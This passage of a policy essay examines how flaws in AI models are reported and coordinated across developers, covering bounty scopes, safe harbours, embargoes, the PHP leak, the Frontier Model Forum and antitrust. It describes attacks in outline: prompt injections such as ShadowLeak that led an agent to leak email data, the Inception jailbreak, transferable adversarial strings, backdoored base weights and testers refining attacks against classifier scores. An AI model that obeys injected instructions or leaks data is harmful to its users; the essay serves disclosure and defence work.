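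The final problem is that some evidence is illegal to possess. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, a finder who attaches the image as proof may commit a crime, even though the image is synthetic. Only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this, although Google directs such reports to a separate process for illegal content. Child-safety specialists recommended giving the evidence to an authorised body and filing a separate flaw report without it.

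### Separate channels for bugs, jailbreaks and harmful content

The three developers in the survey all separate ordinary security bugs from jailbreaks and harmful content, but in different ways.

OpenAI has two public bounty programmes. The older one pays for reports of security vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) launched the newer one on 25 March 2026 to pay for reports of safety and abuse problems that may not count as vulnerabilities, such as a prompt injection that makes a user's AI agent leak private data. Staff can move a report between the programmes, so choosing the wrong one should do little harm. The newer programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons, and invites researchers to apply.

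Anthropic's channels are harder to follow. In May, Anthropic (2026) closed the disclosure programme that Longpre and colleagues had surveyed and moved its reports into a public bounty. Under the bounty's terms, Anthropic pays for flaws in its infrastructure and code, and asks people to email it about jailbreaks, harmful content and similar concerns. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a different email address for the same purpose. Another bounty, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, is open only to accepted applicants and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Anthropic also has a public form for reporting such jailbreaks.

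Google used to handle AI reports through a programme for product abuse, but in October 2025 it announced a dedicated AI bounty in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). Google's managers admitted that the scope of the old rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the new bounty excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, but TechRadar lists prompt injections among the flaws covered. Longpre and colleagues found that Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three, sending those that merely produce forbidden content elsewhere, which probably explains the difference. Google wants people to report content problems through the feedback tools in its products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google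 Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

| Developer | Bug in code or infrastructure | Jailbreak | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security bounty | Occasional private campaigns | Content report form |
| Anthropic | Public bounty | Email; separate bounty and form for universal biological jailbreaks | Email |
| Google | AI bounty | Feedback tools in the product | Feedback tools; separate process for illegal content |

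A serious flaw may not clearly fit any of these channels. The Fable 5 jailbreak, which led to the June 2026 export order, concerned hacking and was, by Anthropic's account, narrow. It therefore qualified for neither the public bounty nor the programme for universal biological jailbreaks. An independent researcher who had found it could have expected no reward and would have had to choose between two email addresses to report it.

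Another gap is the handling of flaws that work only some of the time. OpenAI accepts a prompt injection of the kind described above only if it works at least half the time. An injection that works on 30% of tries would not qualify, even though an attacker using a script to repeat it would soon succeed. A threshold keeps staff from spending time on flukes, but it would make more sense if it depended on how easily an attacker can try again.

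Piao and colleagues found a similar pattern among the companies whose policies mention AI. All nine that mentioned improper access to data accepted reports of it, as did 10 of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection. Only 3 of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them, and only 1 of the 7 that mentioned hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. The researchers also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported AI incidents. Most of the incidents concerned unsafe content, whereas the companies concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. The real mismatch may be smaller, because the incidents come from a public database that relies partly on journalists, who can see a chatbot's offensive answer more easily than a hidden data theft.

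### Why developers turn jailbreaks away

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives two practical reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so it is hard to identify a victim. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide who was first when nobody can tell whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same flaw. In a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, Google adds that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts that a search engine would find.

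The argument about a user's own session works for rude language but not for weapons, because a biological attack would harm people other than the user. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to accept this, since both pay for biological jailbreaks in restricted programmes. They avoid an open offer to pay for every jailbreak, and they have a good case for doing so. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that a surge of AI-assisted vulnerability reports had overwhelmed some organisations, and that the Internet Bug Bounty had stopped taking new reports. Anthropic now requires a working demonstration with each bounty report and may close theoretical reports written by AI.

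Refusing to pay for jailbreak reports is easier to defend than giving researchers a worse channel for submitting them. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days, but does not clearly extend the promise to jailbreaks reported by email. A researcher who hears nothing for weeks may reasonably conclude that posting the jailbreak on social media is the only way to get attention.

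### When a developer calls a flaw expected behaviour

Seven of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied exclude some AI reports on the grounds that the model is behaving as expected. The travel company Skyscanner, for example, describes some issues as acceptable behaviour for a language model. DeepSeek took a similar view of the Inception jailbreak in 2025, but CERT/CC was coordinating that case and published a note on it anyway. A finder who had reported only to DeepSeek would have had no one else to dispute that view.

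Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can switch on a mode in which the agent edits files in the current folder without asking each time. Other software on the computer may then run some of those files. In its bounty terms, Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who chose the mode and does not count it as a vulnerability.

This position is reasonable, because the mode is meant to edit without asking. A finder could reply that users who agree to unattended edits may not realise that this can also mean running whatever the agent writes, and that Anthropic is better placed than they are to prevent the misunderstanding. Anthropic does treat it as a vulnerability when Claude Code gets past the prompt that asks permission to run a command. The terms therefore distinguish what the user allowed from what they didn't, which is sensible as long as users understand what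 they are allowing.

### Two reports to OpenAI, a year apart

ShadowLeak was a prompt injection flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that could have exposed private data from a user's email. Researchers at the security firm Radware reported it on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts OpenAI's security bounty. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw by early August and marked the report as resolved on 3 September, 77 days after receiving it, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. Radware had seen no sign of attackers using the flaw.

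The second case went much faster. Zenity Labs, another security firm, found a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents that could have let an attacker control an AI agent inside a victim's company. Zenity named it AgentForger and reported it on 4 June 2026. OpenAI accepted the report within a day and had fixed the flaw by 8 June, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*.

OpenAI handled AgentForger about ten times faster than it had handled ShadowLeak a year earlier, but this may be due more to differences between the flaws than to OpenAI's staff. AgentForger was largely a variant of a familiar kind of web bug, which engineers can often remove by changing what a page accepts. ShadowLeak depended on the model following instructions in text that it should have treated as data, and no developer has a general fix for that. Both reporting firms also had the advantage of reporting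 a clear threat to customers' data, which every major developer accepts as a security matter.

### What a researcher risks

Testing someone else's system can break laws and contracts, even if the tester means well. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation. People who test a chatbot usually have an account, which gives them permission to use it under the terms of service. Whether breaking those terms makes access unauthorised has long been disputed.

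The terms often prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, argue that broad readings of these bans deter researchers. They work for HackerOne, which runs bounties for companies including Anthropic and so benefits when more people report flaws. Still, the bans fit AI research badly. To show that a jailbreak works on 5% of tries, a researcher has to send hundreds of prompts, which is impractical by hand.

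Copyright law adds another risk. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing the technical measures that protect copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office grants limited exemptions for research, but testing a model for bias or dangerous advice may not be security research in the usual sense. HackerOne has therefore supported a separate exemption for good-faith AI research. It has also urged the US Justice Department to extend its protections for good-faith security research to AI research.

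An account ban may be a more immediate worry than legal action. A developer can suspend an account without going to court, and a researcher cannot keep studying a hosted model without access to it. With ordinary software, a researcher can usually keep testing the copy on their own machine.

### What safe harbours cover

A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that protects researchers who act in good faith. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues examined, 67% of those mentioning AI had a safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of the others. These clauses vary in strength. The sample wording in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), published in July by five cybersecurity organisations from four countries, is useful to compare with Anthropic's terms.

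Under the sample wording, a company agrees to treat research that follows its policy in good faith as authorised. This matters because liability under anti-hacking laws depends on authorisation. The company also promises not to pursue or recommend legal action and, if someone else takes the researcher to court, to make the authorisation known.

Anthropic promises only that it will not pursue legal action itself, and only if the researcher has acted in good faith "in our sole determination". It does not call the research authorised or offer to speak up if a third party sues. Neither Anthropic's clause nor the sample wording mentions account bans. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's promise covers people who test for jailbreaks. The promise applies to research that follows the policy, and the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope while inviting people to report them.

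To keep Anthropic's safe harbour, a researcher must not tell any third party about a vulnerability without the company's written confirmation. Anthropic makes an exception for similar flaws in other companies' services, and its disclosure policy asks researchers to send each affected company a separate report. But CERT/CC and government agencies are third parties too, so if the rule is read literally, a researcher who takes an unanswered report to a national cybersecurity agency could lose the safe harbour. Anthropic may never enforce the rule that way, but a cautious researcher would have to ask the company first.

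The application-only bounty is stricter. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's express permission, even after the company has fixed it. If the jailbreak also works on a Google model, the finder needs Anthropic's consent to warn Google. A jailbreak that reveals how to make a biological weapon could stay dangerous on other models long after Anthropic has blocked it, which is a serious reason for secrecy but also the reason other developers need to hear about it.

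State laws have not filled these gaps. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten bills on advanced AI from seven US states. Four of the bills are now law. The bills create no new offences for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbour for good-faith security research that uses an advanced model. Disclose.io, which campaigns for such protections, focuses mainly on people who use AI to test other systems. It expects developers to respond to the bills by refusing more security-related requests, though it presents this as an inference.

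### When researcher and developer are in different countries

A company can promise not to sue, but it cannot bind a prosecutor, least of all a foreign one. A researcher in Brazil who tests an American model has to consider both Brazilian and American law, and a clause written for US courts may be little help in Brazil. The guidance advises companies to have lawyers adapt the sample wording to their own jurisdiction, which protects the company better than it protects a foreign researcher.

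Some researchers cannot use the official channels on normal terms. Anthropic's rules exclude anyone on a sanctions list and anyone who lives in "any country that has been sanctioned by the United States Government". The phrase is vague, because the US has imposed sanctions on people or organisations in many countries, including some with strong security researchers. Piao and colleagues found restrictions on who may take part in 38% of the policies that mention AI, often based on a person's country or legal status, for example under export controls.

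A developer has to obey sanctions law, and paying a bounty to a person under sanctions could be a crime. Reading a report without paying for it does not raise the same legal problem, and the flaw remains even if the developer refuses the report. A finder who gets neither payment nor protection has more reason to publish the flaw or sell it to someone else. The developer then learns of it later, possibly from its customers.

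### The July 2026 guidance

The guidance comes from CISA, the US National Security Agency, the national cyber security centres of the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and JPCERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports in Japan. It is voluntary and is addressed to software manufacturers and online service providers.

They want each company to publish a disclosure policy and open it to everyone, regardless of nationality or age, although they accept that sanctions may prevent some cooperation. The policy should allow the widest possible range of tests, because attackers won't respect arbitrary limits. It should also list what a report must contain and set time frames for fixing and publishing flaws. Companies should acknowledge reports quickly, for instance within two or three business days, and consider accepting anonymous ones. Once staff have a fix, they should let the finder check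 it, and then staff should look for other flaws of the same kind.

The paper also opposes blanket secrecy and advises companies to avoid non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes, in which a company repairs a flaw without mentioning it. It warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw independently and a leak becomes more likely as more people learn of it.

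Anthropic already follows some of this advice. It acknowledges vulnerability reports within three business days and publishes a security.txt file, a standard text file that tells people where to report flaws, on its website. The non-disclosure agreement in its jailbreak bounty goes against the advice. Google's use of product feedback tools for jailbreaks arguably does too, since the advice is to keep vulnerability reports out of customer support channels, where staff may overlook or accidentally disclose them.

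The guidance never mentions AI. Its general advice applies to AI developers that sell a hosted service, since they are online service providers. But the guidance defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in software, hardware or configuration. A developer that does not consider a jailbreak to be such a weakness could follow every recommendation and still have no process for handling jailbreaks.

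Some of the advice would cause problems if an AI developer copied it unchanged. For example, it includes repeated access to a system among the activities a company may prohibit. With ordinary software, one successful test is often enough to show that a flaw exists, and further access only adds risk. But an AI model's answers vary, so a researcher needs repeated access to find out whether a flaw is real and how often it works. Anthropic's rule against tools that generate substantial amounts of traffic raises the same difficulty. To be useful for AI, such a rule would need to specify how many automated tests a researcher may run, and at what rate.

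## How one report reaches every affected developer

Even if a developer acknowledges a report within a day and fixes the flaw within a week, its competitors' users may remain exposed to the same attack. Unless the finder contacts every affected company, those left out depend on the developer that received the report to warn them.

### Why flaws transfer between AI systems

Developers of competing models train them on overlapping text, mostly use variants of one architecture (the transformer), and use similar examples to teach them to refuse dangerous requests. A dangerous request disguised in a way unlike any of those examples, such as Inception's story within a story, may therefore get past several models.

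The best-known demonstration is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou and colleagues. They used the weights of small open-weight models to search by computer for near-gibberish strings that made those models comply with harmful requests. They then added the same strings to requests for commercial chatbots whose weights they had never seen. The strings worked on about two thirds of the harmful requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. Because an attack's success can vary this much between systems, someone has to test each one to find out whether it has the flaw.

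The strings worked especially well on OpenAI's models. Zou and colleagues suggested this was because Vicuna, one of the open models in their search, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and the new model could inherit some of the original's weaknesses. Distillation may now carry flaws across borders. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, has said the Chinese company Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable in developing its Kimi K3 model. A distilled model may also be easier to misuse, because the original's safeguards don't reliably carry over.

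Some flaws affect several systems because the systems share a component. A company that adapts an open-weight base model for its own product may inherit a backdoor hidden in the weights. The deserialization bugs in PyTorch Lightning affected anyone who used a vulnerable version to load an untrusted file.

Who needs to hear about a flaw depends on why several systems share it. If the flaw is a bug in a framework, the maintainers can publish one fix for everybody. If it is in a base model, every company that has built on the model should be told, but nobody has a complete list of those companies. If the systems share the flaw because they were trained in similar ways, there is no shared part to repair, so each developer has to make its own fix.

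### Why developers rarely warn their rivals

A developer that receives a report of a jailbreak can often guess that other models have the same weakness. If it warns their makers, it uses its engineers' and lawyers' time and reveals a weakness in its own product, perhaps before it has a fix. Most of the benefit goes to its competitors. This is probably why Longpre and colleagues found so little evidence of sharing.

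A developer still has reasons to warn a rival. The rival may return the favour, and a serious attack using any company's model could bring tighter rules for all of them. But the developer can't count on the rival to reciprocate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

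A developer can more easily warn its competitors about a flaw it plans to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions that Anthropic published several jailbreaks and that the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies. Anthropic gave up little by sharing these jailbreaks, since its competitors could have read about them anyway. Flaws that a developer intends to fix quietly are a better test of its willingness to share, but outsiders rarely learn about them.

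### Running one case with many vendors

When developers don't warn one another, a coordinator can do it for them. The coordinator must first work out which vendors have the flaw. For ordinary software, this usually means tracing who has included a faulty component. For a jailbreak it can be easier, because anyone with accounts on the main chatbots can test the prompt on each one enough times to see if it works. A flaw in a base model is harder to trace, since companies don't always reveal which model their product uses.

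Next, the coordinator invites the vendors. Since 2020 CERT/CC has done this through VINCE, its online platform. Staff open a case for the flaw and add the finder and the vendors, who can read the report and discuss it with CERT/CC and one another. Each vendor can record whether it is affected and write a statement for publication. If a vendor has no security contact, staff have to find someone there who will respond, and the other participants may have to wait.

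The participants then need to agree on a single embargo. Allen Householder of CERT/CC set out rules for this in 2022 in Vultron, a formal model of cases with many parties. Each participant tracks its own progress as it receives the report, decides whether it is valid, and then accepts it for work, defers it or closes it. The embargo applies to the whole case. Someone proposes an end date, the others accept it or ask for a different one, and they can revise it later. Vultron also tracks whether each vendor knows about the flaw, has a fix ready and has deployed it, as well as whether the public knows about the flaw, whether an exploit is available and whether attacks have begun.

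If one vendor wants a 30-day embargo and another wants 90 days, Vultron recommends accepting the 30 days and then negotiating an extension, so that the case is under embargo while they negotiate. The embargo should end early if the flaw or a working exploit becomes public, or if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

On the agreed date, the vendors publish their advisories and the coordinator publishes a joint note. With ordinary software, the vendors also release their fixes at the same time, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Developers of hosted AI models have less need to wait for one another, because an attacker can't compare versions of a model on OpenAI's servers, for example, in the same way. Each company can deploy its fix as soon as the fix is ready and withhold only the details until the agreed date.

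Vultron fits jailbreaks less well in other respects. It treats a fix as either ready or not ready, but a developer may only be able to reduce a jailbreak's success rate from one in three attempts to one in fifty. Before the case opens, the participants would need to agree on how low that rate must be for the jailbreak to count as fixed.

### Who answered CERT/CC

CERT/CC's 2025 case on Inception and the second jailbreak shows how little a coordinator can do when vendors don't cooperate. DeepSeek gave the only published reply, three weeks after CERT/CC notified it. It argued that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the finder's example were hallucinations, so the model had not leaked anything. The record lists DeepSeek's status for the second jailbreak as unknown. CERT/CC recorded no statement from the other six companies, including OpenAI.

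OpenAI had been more forthcoming a few months earlier, when the case concerned only its own product. A January 2025 note by Christopher Cullen of CERT/CC, on the ChatGPT jailbreak that used questions about a period of history, includes a vendor statement thanking the finder, who later reported Inception. Two cases prove little, but a company's silence is easier to notice in a note about that company alone than in a list of seven.

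Staff at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) considered the two jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought the risk was higher because the jailbreaks worked on so many services. A severity score for a single product would not reflect that added risk. CERT/CC's data record for the note has no severity score and no CVE numbers.

### How each added party raises the risk of a leak

Every organisation that joins a case is another place from which the secret can escape. Suppose that each one has a 0.1% chance of leaking in any week, and that leaks are independent. This figure is invented, and only the comparison between the results matters. If n organisations know about the flaw for w weeks, the chance of at least one leak is

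1 − 0.999^(n × w)

| Who knows, and for how long | n × w | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 8 developers for 7 weeks | 56 | 5.4% |
| 100 organisations for 7 weeks | 700 | 50.4% |
| 8 developers for 7 weeks, and 92 others for the last week only | 148 | 13.8% |

A coordinator can therefore include many parties while keeping the risk moderate by telling most of them late. That works for companies that only need to install a fix, but not for those that have to develop one.

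Leaving a developer out also puts users at risk. Suppose ten equally popular chatbots have the same jailbreak, nine of the developers know, and the coordinator is deciding whether to tell the tenth. If the coordinator doesn't, publication will expose the tenth developer's users, who are 10% of the total. If the coordinator does and the tenth developer leaks the jailbreak, all ten developers' users are exposed. Assuming each exposed user suffers the same harm either way, the coordinator should tell the tenth developer if its chance of leaking is below 10%.

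On these assumptions, a developer should be included in the case if its chance of leaking is smaller than its share of the affected users. A large developer is nearly always worth telling, even if it is somewhat careless. A start-up with 0.1% of the users and a 1% chance of leaking is not worth telling. This is hard on its customers, and is another reason to use late notice. If a developer's government might obtain the report and use it for attacks, the coordinator should include that risk in the developer's chance of leaking.

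One leak makes others more likely, because a rumour encourages people to look for the flaw and talk about it. The risk also varies by company, since some will tell hundreds of employees and others only three.

### The PHP leak

An embargo with far more participants broke down in October 2026. It covered two flaws in PHP, which is ordinary software, but the coordination steps were much the same as they would be for a flaw in several AI models.

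A PHP developer had seen signs of one of the flaws in 2024, but the security team knew of no way to exploit it and could not agree on a fix. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay a structural failure. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported an attack that let a stranger run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and another firm, Wiz, reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August. Because several teams had found the same flaw within two weeks, the PHP team could not safely assume that attackers would miss it.

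The PHP project publishes source code, which other organisations turn into the versions that people install. The fix therefore had to pass through Linux distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, and through the makers of ready-made server images. According to Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the PHP team could not reach, and companies such as Cloudflare prepared firewall rules to protect websites that would be slow to update. Close to 100 vendors were eventually working under the same embargo.

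The flaws stayed secret for ten weeks, then leaked in several places at once on 20 October, two days before the planned release. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) lists an anonymous post on the forum Hacker News, a screenshot of an exploit tool, a short video of an attack and a public confirmation by the security firm watchTowr. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day.

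The next morning Chainguard, a company that supplies hardened versions of software, published its fixed copies of PHP more than six hours before the new release time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that several vendors had confirmed attacks, which would have justified an early release under disclosure guidelines, and that he immediately notified the group. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing for the flaw and that Chainguard had not communicated with the PHP team. Barnes (2026) sides with Adermann in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, arguing that no embargo would last if probing could end it, because someone is always probing.

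Barnes is right about that, but Lorenc had a better argument. On 16 October a researcher told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, before it had any details, the company found the flaw using its own tools and a frontier AI model with a basic prompt. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, three days before the public leak. As AI tools improve, embargoes will probably have to be shorter, because a rumour about which product has a flaw may be nearly as useful to an attacker as the details.

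The leak also led to bad advice for defenders. The most common advice was to turn off a particular PHP setting, but Daubois explains that this helped with only one of the two flaws. None of the write-ups he read mentioned the official advisory's first temporary measure for the other flaw. Even so, Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a wave of mass hacking was largely averted. The ten weeks of preparation probably helped, even though the last two days went wrong.

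A jailbreak would be more dangerous to leak in one respect, since an attacker may need only a screenshot of the prompt. But the developer of a hosted model can respond without waiting for distributors or customers. With an open-weight model, the prompt is just as easy to copy, and the fix has to reach everyone who runs the model, without the established distributors that PHP had.

### A central body or a routing tool

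*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes an AI Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive flaw reports in a standard format and pass them to the developers and others affected. A finder would only have to write one report. With enough staff, the center could also test a jailbreak on other companies' models, follow up with vendors that don't answer, and hold everyone to one publication date.

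Such a centre would be hard to set up because of the power it would have. If developers paid for it, it might hesitate to publish over their objections. If the US government paid, as CISA does for CERT/CC's notes, foreign developers might distrust the centre. Its funding could also run out, as almost happened to the CVE Program. Its staff would have to decide whom to tell first, and whether to tell a Chinese company about a jailbreak that helps people make biological weapons. Longpre and colleagues have since acknowledged that a central coordinator needs rules that parties with competing interests can trust, and that a collection of reports on unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

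Their newer design, the FLARE-AI tool, doesn't use a central collection. The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the finder to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report. Otherwise, it shows the questions relevant to the case. Only six fields are required, though a detailed report can have up to 30.

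The tool then produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the affected model. The finder can choose from dozens of developers, agencies, coordinators and databases, and the tool sends the report through their systems or by email. The finder can also download the report and send it themselves. By default, the tool keeps no copy on its server.

The finder therefore decides who hears about the flaw. This protects finders who don't trust a particular company or government, but it also lets an inexperienced finder send a dangerous jailbreak to forty organisations in a few seconds. Some possible recipients, such as the AI Incident Database, make reports public. A finder who sends a report to both Anthropic and CERT/CC could also lose safe harbour on a literal reading of Anthropic's terms.

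After a report reaches eight companies, they still need to agree on a common date, and someone has to ask those that haven't replied what they are doing. The tool seems most useful when CERT/CC is among the recipients and agrees to run the case.

The tool stores nothing, so it should be cheap to run, and most of the cost will fall on the organisations that have to read the reports. Longpre and colleagues concede that large developers will find it easier than small ones to connect their systems to it. They consulted mainly North American and European organisations, including Meta and NVIDIA, which have released open-weight models, and Hugging Face, which hosts such models. They did not consult any Chinese developers.

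Nobody has yet measured whether the tool increases reporting, speeds up triage or improves coordination. The evidence so far comes from the team's trials with security researchers, who pointed out confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team fixed. These trials suggest that willing people can complete the form, but the more important test is whether the tool helps all affected developers, not just the first, fix a flaw sooner.

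### The Frontier Model Forum

Rival AI developers already share information about flaws through the Frontier Model Forum. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that the industry-supported non-profit has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data, threats such as particular attackers, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons.

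Under the agreement, a company that receives a rival's jailbreak can use it only for purposes related to safety and security, such as testing its own model, improving its safeguards or creating training examples that close a known gap. This presumably rules out telling the rival's customers about it. These limits reduce the commercial risk of sharing, but the agreement doesn't require a member to share any particular flaw.

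The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, confirms that members have exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. In May the Forum added that the exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It has given no counts, delays or examples of specific fixes, so outsiders can't tell how quickly a typical jailbreak reaches the other members, or whether it reaches them at all.

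The Forum's members provide the information and decide what to share. Five of the eight companies whose services had the Inception flaw are members, but DeepSeek, Mistral and X are not. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI and all start-ups are also outside the Forum. The Forum doesn't exclude open-weight developers, since Meta is a member, but no Chinese developer belongs to it. Although its 2025 case had weaknesses, CERT/CC notified DeepSeek, Mistral and X, which the Forum would have missed.

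The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring arrangements with governments. Some of its members have also been working together in a smaller group. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that it had been cooperating with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

A common severity scale could help members decide which flaws to pass on first. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum proposed one for jailbreaks in November, based on how much capability an attacker gains, how broadly the method works and how easy it is to use.

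### Does antitrust law stop developers from sharing?

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the harms and benefits of most others. Developers have suggested for years that this law discourages them from cooperating on security.

In Just Security's account of how this fear works in practice, an engineer who finds a flaw that affects a competitor has to ask their own company's lawyers before making contact. The answer depends on the facts of each case, and an official opinion from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission often takes months. In late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which had offered some reassurance. The article was written by people who had developed a legislative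 proposal on the subject, so they have an interest in the problem seeming serious.

The fear of antitrust law seems exaggerated for a plain warning about a flaw, which needn't mention prices, customers or release plans. In 2014 the two agencies declared that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and the Forum's members have been sharing jailbreaks under rules that its lawyers helped design. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that developers have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the large companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

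Still, an unfounded fear of breaking antitrust law can keep a company from calling other developers, particularly if it is a start-up with no antitrust lawyer. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can reduce the need for companies to negotiate with one another by relaying the report and setting the publication date.

The legal risk is greater when developers agree on what to do about a flaw. If three of them agreed to withdraw their models until all three had fixed a serious jailbreak, that would limit what customers could buy, and a court might treat it as an illegal restriction of output even if the motive was safety. Much of the current dispute is about such agreements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) asks whether developers need special protection to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities.

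The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would let companies exchange information about listed AI security risks without violating antitrust law. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. The bill would not protect price-fixing or exchanges of price information, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop an arrangement likely to increase the listed risks overall.

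The list covers a jailbreak that substantially helps someone build a biological weapon. It probably doesn't cover a prompt injection that steals an ordinary user's email, unless the theft benefits a hostile state or contributes to one of the other listed dangers. Existing law would therefore still govern many transferable flaws.

A company relying on the exemption would also have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. A company receiving information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. Lawyers would probably still want to review each exchange, but they would have clearer rules to apply.

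The bill would do little to protect warnings to Chinese developers. The first risk it lists is that China or another named country, or an entity it controls, might develop or use AI in a way that threatens US security. An American company that sent DeepSeek details of a dangerous jailbreak might struggle to show that it was reducing the listed risks, even if DeepSeek's model had the same flaw. Warnings to Mistral would raise fewer security objections, but a US exemption would not protect the sender or Mistral from European competition law.

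## How government testers report flaws to AI companies

Government bodies such as the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States test leading companies' AI models with the companies' permission and tell them what they find. Their staff don't have to search for a reporting form or worry about a lawsuit, and they have far more access to the models than independent researchers do. The companies have to trust a government with working attacks on their products.

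### What the agreements provide

CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

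UK AISI also works through voluntary arrangements. It has collaborated with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers secure their systems. A finding may therefore interest officials as well as the company that has to fix the flaw.

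Developers often give the testers models with some or all of the safeguards removed. A tester can develop an attack on the unprotected model first, then refine it against progressively stronger defences. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company also gave UK AISI prototypes of safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for such misuse, and it switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI a list of known vulnerabilities and live scores from its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. The scores show testers how close a failed attack came to succeeding.

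It is much less clear what the testers may keep. NIST says that evaluators from across the US government may take part and that they give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. It also says the agreements support classified testing. Its announcement doesn't set a time limit for keeping a jailbreak or bar any agency from having one.

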